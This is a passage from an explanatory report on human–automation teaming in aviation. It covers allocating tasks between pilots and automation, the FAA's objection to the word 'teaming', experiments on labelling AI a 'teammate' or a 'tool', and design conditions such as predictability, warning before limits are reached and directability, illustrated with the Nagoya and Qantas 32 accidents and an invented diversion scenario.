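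| Interruptions | How often the automation breaks into the pilot's work |
| Boundary conditions | How long the automation spends in situations it cannot fully handle |
| Adaptation | Whether the pilot can still adjust how he or she works to suit the situation |
| Stability | How predictable the pilot's work is |
| Mission performance | Thrust used, time to land, and air traffic restrictions missed |

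Johnson and colleagues tried the measures on an airliner's arrival and approach, comparing four ways of dividing the work between the pilot and the automation. In the most automated, which airlines did not yet use, controllers' instructions went by data link straight into the flight management system. In the second, the pilot received the instructions and typed them in. In the third, the computer steered the aircraft along its route while the pilot set the altitudes and speeds. In the most manual, the pilot set every target, including heading, and the autopilot followed them.

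An unexpected tailwind illustrates what the measures can detect. In the most automated arrangement, the automation manages the path, but only the pilot can extend the flaps, landing gear and speed brakes. The tailwind carries the aircraft above its planned path, so the automation lowers the nose to return to it, which increases the speed. At 10 knots above the planned speed, the pilot gets a message that the aircraft needs more drag and has to extend the speed brakes. If the aircraft still goes more than 400 feet off the path, the system stops following the path and tracks speed instead, ignoring any altitude restrictions along the route. The pilot must then tell the controller.

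Each agent can do its own job. But under this allocation, the pilot has little to do until the automation reaches its limits, and must then act quickly on a problem that he or she has only been watching. The Fitts list would not have predicted this, but the counts of interruptions and boundary conditions are designed to detect it.

Johnson and colleagues used a computer model of a pilot to test the four arrangements in an ordinary arrival, a late descent, a re-routing and the tailwind. They also varied how thoroughly the simulated pilot monitored and how many tasks it could handle at once. Designers can use this method to compare allocations before they build anything, but the comparison is only as reliable as the assumptions about how pilots behave. In particular, the workload measure counts actions and the time they take, so it could easily miss the effort of working out what the automation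 is doing.

### What each agent must observe, predict and direct

Feigh and Pritchett want to keep teamwork within reasonable limits, but a group of robotics researchers led by Matthew Johnson (no connection with the Georgia Tech report) made it the main object of design. *Coactive Design* (2014) describes their method, which begins with interdependence. The researchers want designers to look for both the help an agent needs and the help that would only improve the work, because a method that asks only whether an agent can do a task will miss the second kind.

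The analysis takes the form of a large table. The designer breaks the work into tasks and lists the capacities that each task requires. For every capacity, the designer records which agent could perform it and whether another agent could assist, and then asks what the agents would have to observe, predict and direct for the arrangement to work:

- **Observe:** each agent can see enough of what the other is doing, and of what state it is in.
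- **Predict:** each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own.
- **Direct:** each can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) had already argued in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* that joint activity depends on the participants being able to predict each other's attitudes and actions. The table turns this requirement into something an engineer can specify: a display, an advance warning or a button.

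All three requirements apply in both directions, as an accident at Nagoya in 1994 illustrates. The Georgia Tech report recounts how the first officer of an Airbus A300 accidentally selected go-around mode, in which the automation abandons the landing and climbs. The captain noticed and called it out, but the first officer did not disengage the mode. He pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot trimmed it up. He felt strong resistance in the control column but did not realise that the autopilot was causing it, and his push did not disengage the autopilot. The aircraft crashed, with fatalities.

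A function allocation would have shown which control surfaces the first officer and the autopilot could each move, while an interdependence analysis would have examined how the first officer could tell what the autopilot was doing and how the autopilot could detect that he was trying to do the opposite. That analysis might not have prevented the crash, because the captain had correctly identified the mode aloud and this still did not lead to the right action.

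The method can also add work, because almost every task could benefit from some kind of help, and each kind may require another display to read or message to acknowledge. Matthew Johnson and colleagues applied the method to a disaster-response robot in a simulated competition. Unlike an aircraft approaching a rooftop, such a robot can often stand still while its operator thinks. The aircraft's designer therefore has to be choosier about which kinds of help are worth the pilot's attention.

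### The same hover mode, designed twice

The automatic hover mode for eVTOL aircraft shows how much can change while the machine's task stays the same. The option from Neogi and colleagues engages by itself below a certain groundspeed, while a hypothetical version engages when the pilot presses a button. In both, software slows the aircraft from wing-borne flight to a hover at the same rate, using the same rotors and control surfaces.

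Suppose the automatic version engages at 20 knots over the ground. On a calm day that is also 20 knots through the air. With a 25-knot headwind, the aircraft reaches the same groundspeed while still flying at 45 knots through the air, when the wing may be providing much more lift. A pilot who has practised on calm days will find that the mode now engages earlier in the slowdown. To anticipate it, the pilot has to keep track of groundspeed and wind while also watching the landing site and other traffic.

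Whether the hover mode has engaged may matter a great deal. In some of the control schemes that Neogi and colleagues illustrate, moving the hand control sideways commands a bank angle or roll rate at higher speeds but a sideways speed near the hover. If engaging the hover mode also switches the controls over, a pilot who is mistaken about the mode will misjudge what moving the control does.

| | Engages automatically | Engages when the pilot commands it |
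|---|---|---|
| Who slows the aircraft | Software | Software |
| What the pilot knows in advance | The threshold, from which he or she must work out the moment | The moment, having chosen it |
| What the pilot must check | Groundspeed and wind beforehand, then whether the mode has engaged and is slowing the aircraft properly | Whether the mode has engaged and is slowing the aircraft properly |
| What could surprise the pilot | The mode engages early, late or not at all | The mode does not respond to the command |
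| What the pilot could forget | To watch for the change | To give the command |

The two versions do differ in allocation, because deciding when to start slowing down is also a task, and a sufficiently detailed allocation would include it. But that allocation would still not show that the pilot has to watch the wind in one version, or that a pilot who gives the command already has a reason to look for the result.

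The commanded version is not necessarily better, because it adds an action at a busy time, and a pilot who forgot to press the button could end up flying by hand the phase that the hover mode was meant to make easier. A simple count would probably show fewer pilot actions for the automatic version, unless it included the checks.

A third possibility is for the software to engage the mode automatically but announce it ten seconds ahead, show on the display where it will happen, and let the pilot postpone it. This resembles the advance notice that one pilot gives another in Pritchett's turbulence example. The software still decides when to begin, unless the pilot objects, and still does all the slowing down, but the pilot can now observe, predict and direct it.

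Designers would need simulator tests to find out whether ten seconds is enough and whether pilots would come to ignore the announcement. When Neogi and colleagues wrote their paper, NASA was studying eVTOL automation, training and procedures. Neogi and colleagues expect designers of new arrangements to need fresh evidence of this kind because there is little operating history.

### Why designers still have to allocate

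Designers of human–machine teams still have to decide who does what. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* states that somebody has to divide the tasks unless complete automation is both mandatory and achievable. Human crews already divide them strictly between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. Adding a machine with no role more specific than helping with everything would make the crew's coordination worse.

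Safety assessment also depends on the pilot's role. In the standard analysis of an aircraft's functions, engineers must describe how each possible failure would affect the crew and how they expect the crew to respond. They can start listing failures of the hover mode before anyone has settled the pilot's role, but they cannot finish the analysis. The expected response to losing the mode just above a rooftop depends on whether the pilot was controlling the aircraft, supervising the software or handling something else.

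So the critics are right that allocation is insufficient, but they have not shown that it is unnecessary. Teaming adds, among other things, a different way to choose the allocation. Neogi and colleagues object that lists of strengths focus attention on the person or the machine separately, and treat human abilities as fixed whatever the design. They recommend considering both together, so that each allocation preserves or improves people's ability to deal with events that nobody planned for. This might mean leaving a task with the pilot even though the machine does it slightly better, because doing it keeps the pilot aware of what is going on.

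There is some evidence that pilots' ability to improvise matters. In a set of major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe, equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of cases, and in more than 45 per cent of those there was no checklist or defined procedure. The figures cover only successful recoveries, so they do not show how often pilots failed to cope or caused the trouble themselves. Still, they show that a designer who removes the pilot's ability to improvise must find something to replace it.

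Teaming also makes the allocation of tasks provisional. Feigh and Pritchett want it settled early, while Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes how people work, in ways designers may discover only once people start using it. Designers can follow both pieces of advice if they choose an allocation early, test it with pilots and are prepared to change it. Revising the design this way is different from letting tasks move between pilot and machine during a flight. A fixed allocation still needs teamwork, but one that changes in flight needs more, because pilot and machine must also agree on who has the task now.

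Teaming also adds a specification of the teamwork. For the hover mode, the task allocation may be a single line stating that the software slows the aircraft. The teamwork specification will be much longer, because it has to cover how far ahead the software warns the pilot, how the pilot can delay or cancel the manoeuvre, what the display shows during it, and what the pilot should do if the software stops halfway.

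## Should the word "teaming" be used at all?

The FAA thinks the word should not be used. Its objection first appeared in July 2024, in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, and applied only to AI. One of the roadmap's seven principles is "Avoid Personification", which means treating AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The agency argues that personifying a machine makes it unclear who is responsible for safe operation, because people may start to think the machine can be responsible. It says personification also gives pilots the false impression that the machine will work and fail as a person would.

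The FAA therefore says that AI can perform autopilot functions and affect the crew's responsibilities, but cannot be a copilot or take part in crew resource management. AI may control some functions of a flight, but its designer and maintainer are accountable for it unless the law places that responsibility elsewhere. The agency also avoids writing about "trust" in AI.

The September 2025 framework extends the principle from AI to all automation. The FAA writes, "Automation is a tool, not a person," and asks the industry to avoid "personifying terminology such as 'teaming' and 'assistant'". The only reason it gives this time is that personification can lead to incorrect mental models of what a system can do. A mental model is a person's working idea of how something behaves, used to predict what it will do next. The advice covers the words that designers, pilots and operators hear. It is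 a guiding principle in a document that the agency calls an initial step, so manufacturers can still use "teaming" in a brochure without breaking a rule.

The FAA does not entirely avoid the words itself. The first of the framework's four categories of automation is "assistive", meaning automation that assists the pilot with a task. The agency could reasonably reply that "assistive" describes what equipment does, while "assistant" gives the equipment a position. But "teaming" is used in both ways. NASA's researchers use it for a way of working, and much of the industry uses it to suggest that the machine has joined the crew.

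### The case against the word

Suppose a manufacturer tells pilots that its automatic hover mode is a teammate. A pilot who takes this seriously might expect it to notice when he is overloaded, sound hesitant when it is unsure, and question an instruction that makes no sense, as a good first officer would. The hover mode may do none of these things. It may also work perfectly until a sensor fails and then do something that no tired or confused person would do. A pilot close to a rooftop has no time to discover these differences. The FAA warns that pilots must not mistake such a system for another human "with whom they can reason or negotiate".

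The second objection is that talking as if the machine had joined the crew could easily lead people to overlook the designer's responsibility. In the FAA's view, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer as automation takes over people's work. Avinash Pinto of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, told the FAA and industry in July 2024 that human names for virtual assistants can obscure who is responsible for what, according to Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot*.

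Some research on blame makes this worry more plausible. Lyons and colleagues report that people blame robots less than human operators for errors, but blame a robot more as its autonomy increases. If the word "teammate" makes a machine seem more independent, people might blame the machine when they should blame the company that built it. This is an inference from the two findings, and a court applying section 91.3 would disregard how a brochure described the machine. But the word could matter more when airlines write policies and investigate their own incidents.

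Critics outside aviation go further and say that machines cannot be teammates at all. In *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, Groom and Nass (2007) argued that people expect a teammate to have a humanlike understanding of the task, a sense of self, and a willingness to put the group's needs before its own, which a robot cannot do because it has no needs. They wanted designers to stop copying human teams and build robots that complement people. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues for powerful tools under human control, partly because designers who model machines on human colleagues may neglect what computers do unusually well.

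In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) object to the word "collaboration" for a different reason. They argue that it implies partners of similar status, each capable of moral responsibility. A machine may have some freedom in how it pursues a goal, but people choose the goal, and their interests may differ from those of the person using the machine. An airline could, for example, set its diversion software to favour airports where it has its own maintenance staff. A captain who thinks of the software as a teammate may not ask whose priorities its suggestions reflect.

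Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, says in the *Communications of the ACM* article "Can AI Make the Team" that people have to consider a human partner's feelings, whereas with a machine only the answers matter.

Defenders of the word often cite dogs as an example. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a human-factors forum, notes that search-and-rescue teams pair people with dogs although dogs lack human cognitive abilities. This answers Groom and Nass well, since it shows that a team member doesn't need a human mind. It is a weaker answer to the FAA, because a handler can see that a dog is a dog and is unlikely to assume that it understands the search plan or will take responsibility for the result, whereas the limits of software that speaks fluent English are much less obvious to its user.

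### The case for the word

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human–AI collaboration, traces the disagreement to two computing pioneers. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider imagined a "symbiosis" in which the computer was something like a colleague, and in 1962 Douglas Engelbart described computers as a means of augmenting human intellect. The review argues that the choice between these views has shaped design, governance and research ever since. If that is even partly true, giving up the word "teaming" might also mean giving up some useful questions.

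Pritchett's address in June 2026 is largely about those questions. She objected less to "tool" than to "autonomy", which implies independence. Aerospace America reported her saying that nobody clears an aircraft for take-off and tells it to "go do whatever you want". In her view, aviation still treats autonomy as an independent actor that takes the controls while people are left to watch. She wants engineers to design the human and machine roles together, and to judge a machine by its skill at teamwork as well as its technical performance. An autopilot that holds its altitude precisely but reaches its limits without warning would fail that test, though it could pass a purely technical one.

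She also said that an interdependent system is harder to design than an independent one. The word "teaming" therefore has a practical use, because a manufacturer that promises a "team" has promised the harder, interdependent system, and customers can ask to see it.

But a designer could do the same work without the word "teaming". An engineer can carry out the interdependence analysis from *Coactive Design* while thinking of the machine as equipment. The FAA also wants the system's behaviour, as the pilot sees it, to be "predictable and unambiguous", and asks designers to consider what information and controls pilots need in unforeseen conditions. Pritchett asks for more, including machines that explain their strategies, but she could put those requests in a specification for a tool.

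Lyons and colleagues defend the word on different grounds, arguing that people respond socially to machines whatever anyone calls them. They cite research in which people applied social rules to machines even though the designers had not intended it, and a study in which people preferred robots from their own group to humans from another. In a further study, about a third of workers asked about technologies they considered intelligent regarded them as teammates. If pilots will react this way regardless, designers should plan for it, and banning the word will not help them.

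That argument is sound but limited, because the FAA could use the same findings to argue against the word. If people already tend to treat a capable machine as a colleague, a word that encourages this is more dangerous.

A better defence of "teaming" is that "tool" can mislead too, because it suggests something that stays passive until someone uses it. In the Nagoya accident, the first officer did not realise that the autopilot was working against him. Nothing in the account suggests that he got his wrong mental model of the automation by thinking of the autopilot as a person, and thinking of it as a passive tool would not have helped him.

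### Experiments on the label

The FAA's reasoning depends on two testable claims. The first is that the label changes what people believe about a system, and the second is that those beliefs lead people to use it worse. The obvious experiment is to give people the same machine under different names.

Three recent papers do this with the two words in dispute. *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025) used a real language model. *Working With AI* (Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues) and *What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026) used written scenarios.

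| Experiment | Participants | What they did | Result of saying "teammate" instead of "tool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flathmann and colleagues | 778, online | Worked with a commercial language model in real time | Higher trust, and more positive sentiment in what people wrote to the AI |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 217, online | Imagined working with AI in a job scenario | People did not necessarily see the AI in the role given. Those who did see a teammate reported more team cohesion |
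| *What's in a Name?*, final experiment | 505 undergraduates | Imagined AI joining their team | People credited the AI with more of a mind. Effects on willingness to use it pulled in opposite directions |

The result from Flathmann and colleagues is the best evidence here for the first step. Both conditions used the same model, so the label alone changed how much people trusted it, and nothing about the model justified the difference. This doesn't show that the label led people into a mistake, because extra trust does harm only when people end up trusting the system more than they should. The researchers also found that people's previous experience with AI predicted how they saw their AI teammate.

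Harris-Watson and her colleagues measured how far participants credited the AI with agency, meaning the ability to plan and pursue goals, and with conscious experience, such as feelings. Calling the AI a "teammate" strengthened both beliefs. Participants who credited it with more agency also tended to see it as more useful and easier to work with, and had a stronger intention to use it. But once the researchers controlled for those beliefs, the label itself had a negative effect on all three. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, Harris-Watson suggests one possible reason, that employees may feel the organisation is devaluing them. A pilot who resents a "teammate" might switch off a useful system, a risk the FAA doesn't mention.

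An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 485 undergraduates, compared the label "teammate" with the milder "support". On a seven-point scale for agency, AI described as a teammate scored 4.68 and AI described as support scored 4.35, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the newcomer was human, the label made no difference. In line with the FAA's concern, the researchers suggest that people rely more on the label for AI because they are much less sure what it can do, whereas they have a fairly settled idea of what a human colleague can do.

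Other experiments varied the description without using the word "teammate", and several found that participants' beliefs changed with the description. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants watched a five-minute video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions but otherwise gave the same information. The companion version changed the mental capacities that people attributed to the models.

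In another experiment, researchers had people use the same mental health chatbot after telling each of them that it was either caring, manipulative or without motives. Most of those told that it was caring agreed after using it, while those told that it had no motives said it had none, according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, said in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that the effect was stronger with a more sophisticated model. This suggests that labels may matter more for the conversational systems now offered to airlines than they did for autopilots.

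*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports scenario experiments with 2,702 people in all, in which describing an AI as sentient changed reactions more, on average, than describing it as autonomous. Calling a machine a "teammate" can suggest that it is both, and the suggestion that it has feelings may affect people more.

### From belief to behaviour

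Evidence for the FAA's second step is thinner. A randomised trial in *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* presented the same aid to 494 members of the public in a humanlike way, as AI, or with neither framing. Trust on a seven-point scale was almost identical in the three groups, at about 4.5. The researchers also checked whether people changed their view of how urgent a medical case was to match the aid's advice:

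| How the aid was presented | Participants | Followed its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 160 | 79.4% |
| As AI | 161 | 76.4% |
| Neither | 173 | 77.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though a larger trial might detect a small effect. This trial did not test the word "teammate", but it measured what people did as well as what they said.

The distinction between trust and reliance is important because one can change without the other. In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) gave 592 people different descriptions of an AI system for choosing electricity tariffs, and found that the descriptions affected trust and reliance independently. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether pilots accept bad advice.

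A label can also fail to change how people see a machine. In *Feeling with a robot*, the researchers expected a humanlike appearance or description to make people see a robot as a team member, but participants saw it more as a tool regardless of how it looked or was described. The researchers' main explanation is that the setting was technical and the robot only displayed each step of a task, which is closer to what a flight management system does than to what a colleague does. The robot's function seems to have affected participants' views more than its description did.

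*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) studied groups of people who worked with an AI assistant. Afterwards, 77 per cent denied that it was part of their team and 93 per cent denied that it was a leader. Yet the assistant had drawn the groups' attention to the parts of the task it mentioned and influenced their choice of words, even when it was unhelpful and they trusted it less. Telling a crew that the diversion software is a tool may therefore give them an accurate belief about its status without protecting them from its influence.

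The experiments provide little evidence about performance. Flathmann and colleagues found that people generally had a high opinion of performance when the model was a teammate, but those opinions may not match actual performance.

The participants in the experiments on labels described here were students, employees, online volunteers and members of the public; none were reported to be pilots or controllers. The study closest to a cockpit setting, reviewed by Lyons and colleagues, used a robotic wingman whose messages emphasised its good intentions towards the pilot. Those messages reduced workload and improved people's view of the collaboration, but the participants were students, and the experiment varied how the machine communicated rather than what it was called.

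Airline pilots train on a particular aircraft and rehearse its failures in a simulator, so a label probably affects them less than it affects a student reading a paragraph about imaginary software. Harris-Watson and her colleagues similarly say of their own work that reactions to a brief description may show the largest effect a label can have, and that people often correct those reactions as they gain experience with the system. But a pilot moving to a new kind of aircraft begins without that experience, and eVTOL operators will need many such pilots.

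The FAA's claim would not be difficult to test directly. Researchers could give two groups of pilots the same automation in a simulator, with manuals that differ only in calling it a teammate or a tool, and then make the automation fail. The time each group took to notice the failure and take over would be much better evidence on the claim than another trust questionnaire.

### Which disagreements are about the word?

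One way to find out is to change the word and see whether anything else has to change. For example, Pritchett could describe the version of the hover mode that gives the pilot ten seconds' notice as good teamwork, while the FAA could describe it as a predictable tool. The software, display and training would be the same either way, so they would disagree only about wording.

Renaming EASA's conversational virtual co-pilot a "flight planning function" would not resolve the FAA's concern. The FAA does not want pilots to think that they can reason or negotiate with a machine, and a conversational system would encourage them to try. A manufacturer could follow all of the FAA's advice on terminology and still give its product a warm voice that says "we" and apologises for its mistakes. Whether a cockpit system should talk like that is a design question, and probably a more important one than what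 to call it.

Defenders of the word "teaming" also disagree in substance about responsibility. Lyons and colleagues write that interdependence implies shared responsibility for getting a task done, and they treat shared accountability between people and machines as a problem for future research. Pritchett defends teaming just as firmly but leaves responsibility with the human, a position closer to the FAA's than to that of the word's other defenders.

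Some writers have proposed compromises. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* suggests "sidekick" and applies it to aircraft maintenance, among other fields. That word seems unlikely to satisfy an agency that objects to "assistant". Harris-Watson and her colleagues think "support" may suit today's AI better than "teammate". "Support" describes what the machine provides without making it sound like a person.

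The FAA's advice is most persuasive for terms that pilots encounter without an explanation, in sales material, on displays and in training. A pilot who sees "AI teammate" on a screen will interpret it from experience with human colleagues. The advice is less persuasive for research papers, which can define "teaming" at the start so that readers can check whether the paper keeps to that definition.

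## What must a machine do to work well with a pilot or controller?

Pilots and controllers can work well with a machine only if it behaves in certain ways, whatever its manufacturer calls it. Researchers have been listing these requirements for more than twenty years. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two in *How to make automated systems team players*. People need to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they need to be able to redirect it smoothly. In *Coactive Design*, Matthew Johnson and colleagues made predictability a separate requirement.

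Other lists are longer. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out ten problems for designers. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA review by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), draws ten principles from research on human crews. *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming requirements* (Tokadlı and Dorneich, 2023) derives 36 requirements from studies of single-pilot airliners and long space missions. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the HAIKU project, has 165. Pritchett's 2026 talk, as Aerospace America reported it, had four.

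Many of the extra entries fill in details, or concern the organisation around the machine. What the machine itself has to do comes down to six conditions:

| The machine must | Challenges from 2004 that this covers | Pritchett's 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Show what it is doing and will do next | Predictability; revealing status and intentions | Announces what it is doing and why |
| Give reasons that a busy person can check | Partly, revealing status and intentions | Explains its strategies in operational terms |
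| Warn before it reaches its limits | The "Basic Compact", a commitment to work together | Knows its limits and asks for help |
| Keep up with what people are trying to do | Adequate models of others; interpreting signals; goal negotiation; collaboration | Adapts to changing goals and conditions |
| Accept direction | Directability | Not on the list |
| Choose its moments to communicate | Attention management; cost control | Not on the list |

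A machine could meet all six requirements without thinking or feeling like a person. Mosier and colleagues report that Pritchett argued in 2009 against treating automation as a team member, because it lacks human thought and emotion. They considered that standard unnecessarily high and asked only for the knowledge and behaviour that teamwork needs. Pritchett's 2026 list also covers behaviour, so the two sides may now be closer.

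Tokadlı and Dorneich would also give the machine a body, gestures and social conversation, largely because the people in their studies preferred them. The six conditions leave these out because a preference is weak evidence that a flight would go better, and the FAA fears that human-like features will mislead pilots. But the preference is partly practical, since pilots often confirm that a colleague has done a checklist item by seeing the colleague move. A display that clearly shows what the machine has just done could serve the same purpose.

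### Actions and reasons

Pilots can plan the next minute only if they know what the machine will do in it. Human crew members can predict one another with little effort because they have learned the same procedures and sit side by side. Good captains also state their plans and say who will do what. Mosier and colleagues cite research in which successful crews were more likely than others to announce new plans and say what they expected to happen.

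To be predictable to a pilot or controller, a machine would have to show its current target, its next action and what will trigger that action. This is fairly easy for software that follows fixed rules, but software that adapts may not settle on its next action until conditions change. Klein, Woods and colleagues found it ironic that making a machine better at adapting to people may make it harder for them to predict. They also rejected the advice to build automation that people barely notice, pointing out that flight management systems already left pilots wondering at times what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

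Pilots need to know the reason for an action as well as see it, so that they can check whether it is a good one. In one study that Mosier and colleagues describe, crews that discussed their situation and justified their opinions were less likely to continue with a plan that no longer fitted the facts. In another, both captains and first officers rated a request for action as more effective when it came with a reason.

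The need for an explanation is greater when a machine-learning model produces the advice. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues that no amount of theoretical training would enable pilots to follow such a model's calculations, so designers have to add a layer that explains the result. The explanation must also be in terms that pilots use. Pilots can check "longer runway, no storms within thirty miles" against the chart and the weather radar, but if they get only a confidence score of 0.84, they have to accept or reject the advice as a whole.

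Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues note that explanations do not necessarily reflect how a system reached its decision. A fluent explanation unconnected with the system's calculation would be worse than none, because it would give the crew false confidence. Designers therefore need to check that the stated reason changes when the real cause of a recommendation changes.

### Reaching the limits

Klein, Woods and colleagues use "Basic Compact" to mean the usually unspoken agreement people make when they work together. Among other things, it requires anyone about to drop out to signal this to the others. In their example, a driver rushing someone to hospital might turn on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that the car's movements are no longer predictable. A first officer does much the same by saying "I'm behind, can you take the radio?"

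Automation can approach the limit of its control without warning the crew. Suppose ice builds up on one wing faster than on the other. The autopilot keeps the wings level by correcting more and more, so the flight looks normal to the crew. By the time the autopilot has almost no correction left to apply, the difference in lift has become severe. The crew must then take over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to control, without knowing why. Mosier and colleagues call this pattern *decompensation*. Klein, Woods and colleagues write that the general problem had been part of several aviation accidents and incidents.

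The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when the correction passes a fixed threshold. But the same amount of correction may be harmless on a gusty approach and a sign of trouble in smooth cruise, so a fixed alarm tends to sound too early on the approach and too late in cruise. A better system would track how much of its correction range it is using, how fast that amount is growing and what is normal for the conditions. It could then display "correcting for right roll, increasing for ten minutes" while the crew still had time to think.

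Recognising limits is harder for a system that interprets a situation than for one that holds the wings level, because the first has to detect old data, missing information and situations unlike anything in its training. In 2017 Mosier and colleagues found that none of the aviation systems they reviewed could tell the pilot when information was out of date or what information the system lacked. AI has advanced a long way since then, but in June 2026 Pritchett still called most autonomous systems' inability to recognise their limits and call for help a core design failure. If a system cannot do this, its human supervisor has to wait for something to go wrong, which people do badly.

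### Goals and commands

A machine can perform its task perfectly and still work against the crew if it lacks information about what they want to do. At Nagoya, the autopilot was commanding a climb while the first officer was trying to land. Two human pilots would have had many clues to such a conflict, because each knows what a normal approach looks like, can see where the other is looking, and can ask questions.

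A machine can infer the crew's intentions from their inputs, the phase of flight and perhaps measurements of their workload, or it can ask them. Asking is more reliable than inferring, but it takes the crew's time and adds to their work. Mosier and colleagues want automation to flag any pilot input that conflicts with earlier inputs or the current plan, and to explain the objection. That check requires only a record of the plan and some rules for what counts as a conflict, so a machine could do it without deeply understanding the pilot.

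Goals also change during a flight. Klein, Woods and colleagues criticised planning software that turns a set of goals into a supposedly complete plan. They wanted plans to stay negotiable and the machine to be able to represent, reveal and revise its goals. If the software cannot represent a new goal, the crew have to work around the software.

When the crew disagree with the machine, they need a way to redirect it without switching it off. Otherwise the pilot has to take over the whole task just when part of it has gone wrong. A captain can tell a first officer to keep flying but stay south of the weather. An equivalent command to a machine would set a boundary and leave the rest of the task unchanged. Klein, Woods and colleagues call such boundaries *policies* and want people to be able to change them while the system is running.

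The sources are less clear about how far this control should go. Mosier and colleagues give people the authority to make decisions, but also want the machine to provide a fail-safe against unsafe human actions. These principles conflict whenever the machine is wrong about what is unsafe. Tokadlı and Dorneich would let the machine change the division of tasks during a flight and notify the pilot "for approval or awareness". If the change needs approval, it doesn't happen until the pilot agrees, but a pilot who is only notified may already have a new duty before learning of it.

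Tokadlı and Dorneich found that pilots wanted the final say but did not want the machine to ask permission repeatedly for similar tasks. One compromise is a veto, as in HAIKU's digital assistant for remote control towers, which takes over repetitive tasks and can carry out certain actions unless the controller stops them. This saves the controller from confirming every routine step, but it also means that silence counts as consent, even when the controller is busy with an aircraft that has just abandoned its landing.

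### When to communicate

Every condition so far adds messages, and each message takes time to read or hear. Crew members usually manage this well. They wait for a colleague to finish on the radio, and effective ones offer information before anyone asks for it. They also acknowledge what they hear, so the speaker knows the message was received. Klein, Woods and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander telephoned a staff member to make sure he had seen it, because the display could not show who had noticed.

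To time its messages well, a machine needs at least some information about what the pilot or controller is doing. It could then hold back a minor message while the pilot is transmitting or the controller is dealing with a conflict between two aircraft. It also needs a way to rank messages by their importance to the current problem and to drop those that are no longer relevant.

Qantas flight 32 shows what can happen without this. In November 2010 an engine of the Airbus A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The crew spent more than ninety minutes working through a large number of alerts, and the monitoring system often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken. Meanwhile, a fuel leak was putting the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually set the alerts aside and asked what was still working, which gave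 them a basis for planning the landing. Each alert may well have been correct, but Mosier and colleagues note that the system, though highly capable, could not evaluate the context and adapt the actions it presented.

### A diversion over Nebraska

HAIKU's prototype diversion assistant weighs factors such as runway length, fuel and passengers' connections, and the crew negotiate with it. An invented example shows how much the six conditions could matter to such a system. On a flight from Boston to Denver, a passenger has severe chest pain over Nebraska. The captain is flying while the first officer talks to a doctor on the ground.

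Suppose first that the assistant meets almost none of the conditions. The captain asks it for options, and it displays Lincoln, Omaha and Denver with scores of 91, 84 and 62. She asks why Lincoln ranks first but gets no explanation, because the assistant produces only scores. She accepts Lincoln and tells the controller. The first officer then reports the doctor's advice that the patient needs a hospital that can open a blocked artery as soon as they land, but the crew has no way to enter this into the assistant.

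While the captain is reading back her new clearance, a chime sounds and a message appears that eleven passengers will miss their connections. A few minutes later, Lincoln disappears from the list. The ranking was based on a weather report nearly an hour old, and a new report puts the crosswind above the aircraft's limit. The display shows neither fact. The first officer asks, "Where did Lincoln go?" They are now descending towards an airport they cannot use, and neither pilot knows whether Omaha has the same weather. A careful crew would have checked the weather themselves, but then the assistant would have saved them little work.

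An assistant that met the conditions would answer the captain's first request differently: "Lincoln, twenty minutes. Omaha, twenty-five. Lincoln weather fifty minutes old, update requested. No hospital data." The captain now knows what she still has to find out. When the doctor's advice arrives, she says, "Hospital comes first. Five minutes doesn't matter." The assistant replies, "Hospital first. Ask dispatch?" She says yes, and the dispatcher finds a hospital in Omaha that can treat the patient on arrival. The captain says, "Omaha, then." The assistant replies, "Omaha. Route ready, not active," and she checks the route before activating it.

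The controller calls, and the assistant stays silent until the captain has read back the clearance. Then it reports, "New weather. Lincoln crosswind above limit. Storm forecast to reach Omaha ten minutes after landing." The captain asks what they will do if the storm arrives early. The assistant answers, "Kansas City, twenty-five minutes further. Fuel sufficient. Hospital not checked." "Get dispatch to check it," she says, "and tell me about the Omaha wind again at 10,000 feet." The assistant does both. The wind is still within limits, and they land at Omaha.

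The better assistant never says "I" or "we", and most of its lines could appear as text on a display. Preparing the route might move it from EASA's Level 1B to Level 2A, if that counts as carrying out an action. Many of its useful features are technically simple, such as showing the age of a weather report and holding a message until the radio is quiet. The hardest remark for it to handle is probably "Five minutes doesn't matter", because it must turn those casual words into a new way of ranking airports. It repeats "Hospital first" so that the captain can catch a misunderstanding before it affects the route.

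### Training and trust

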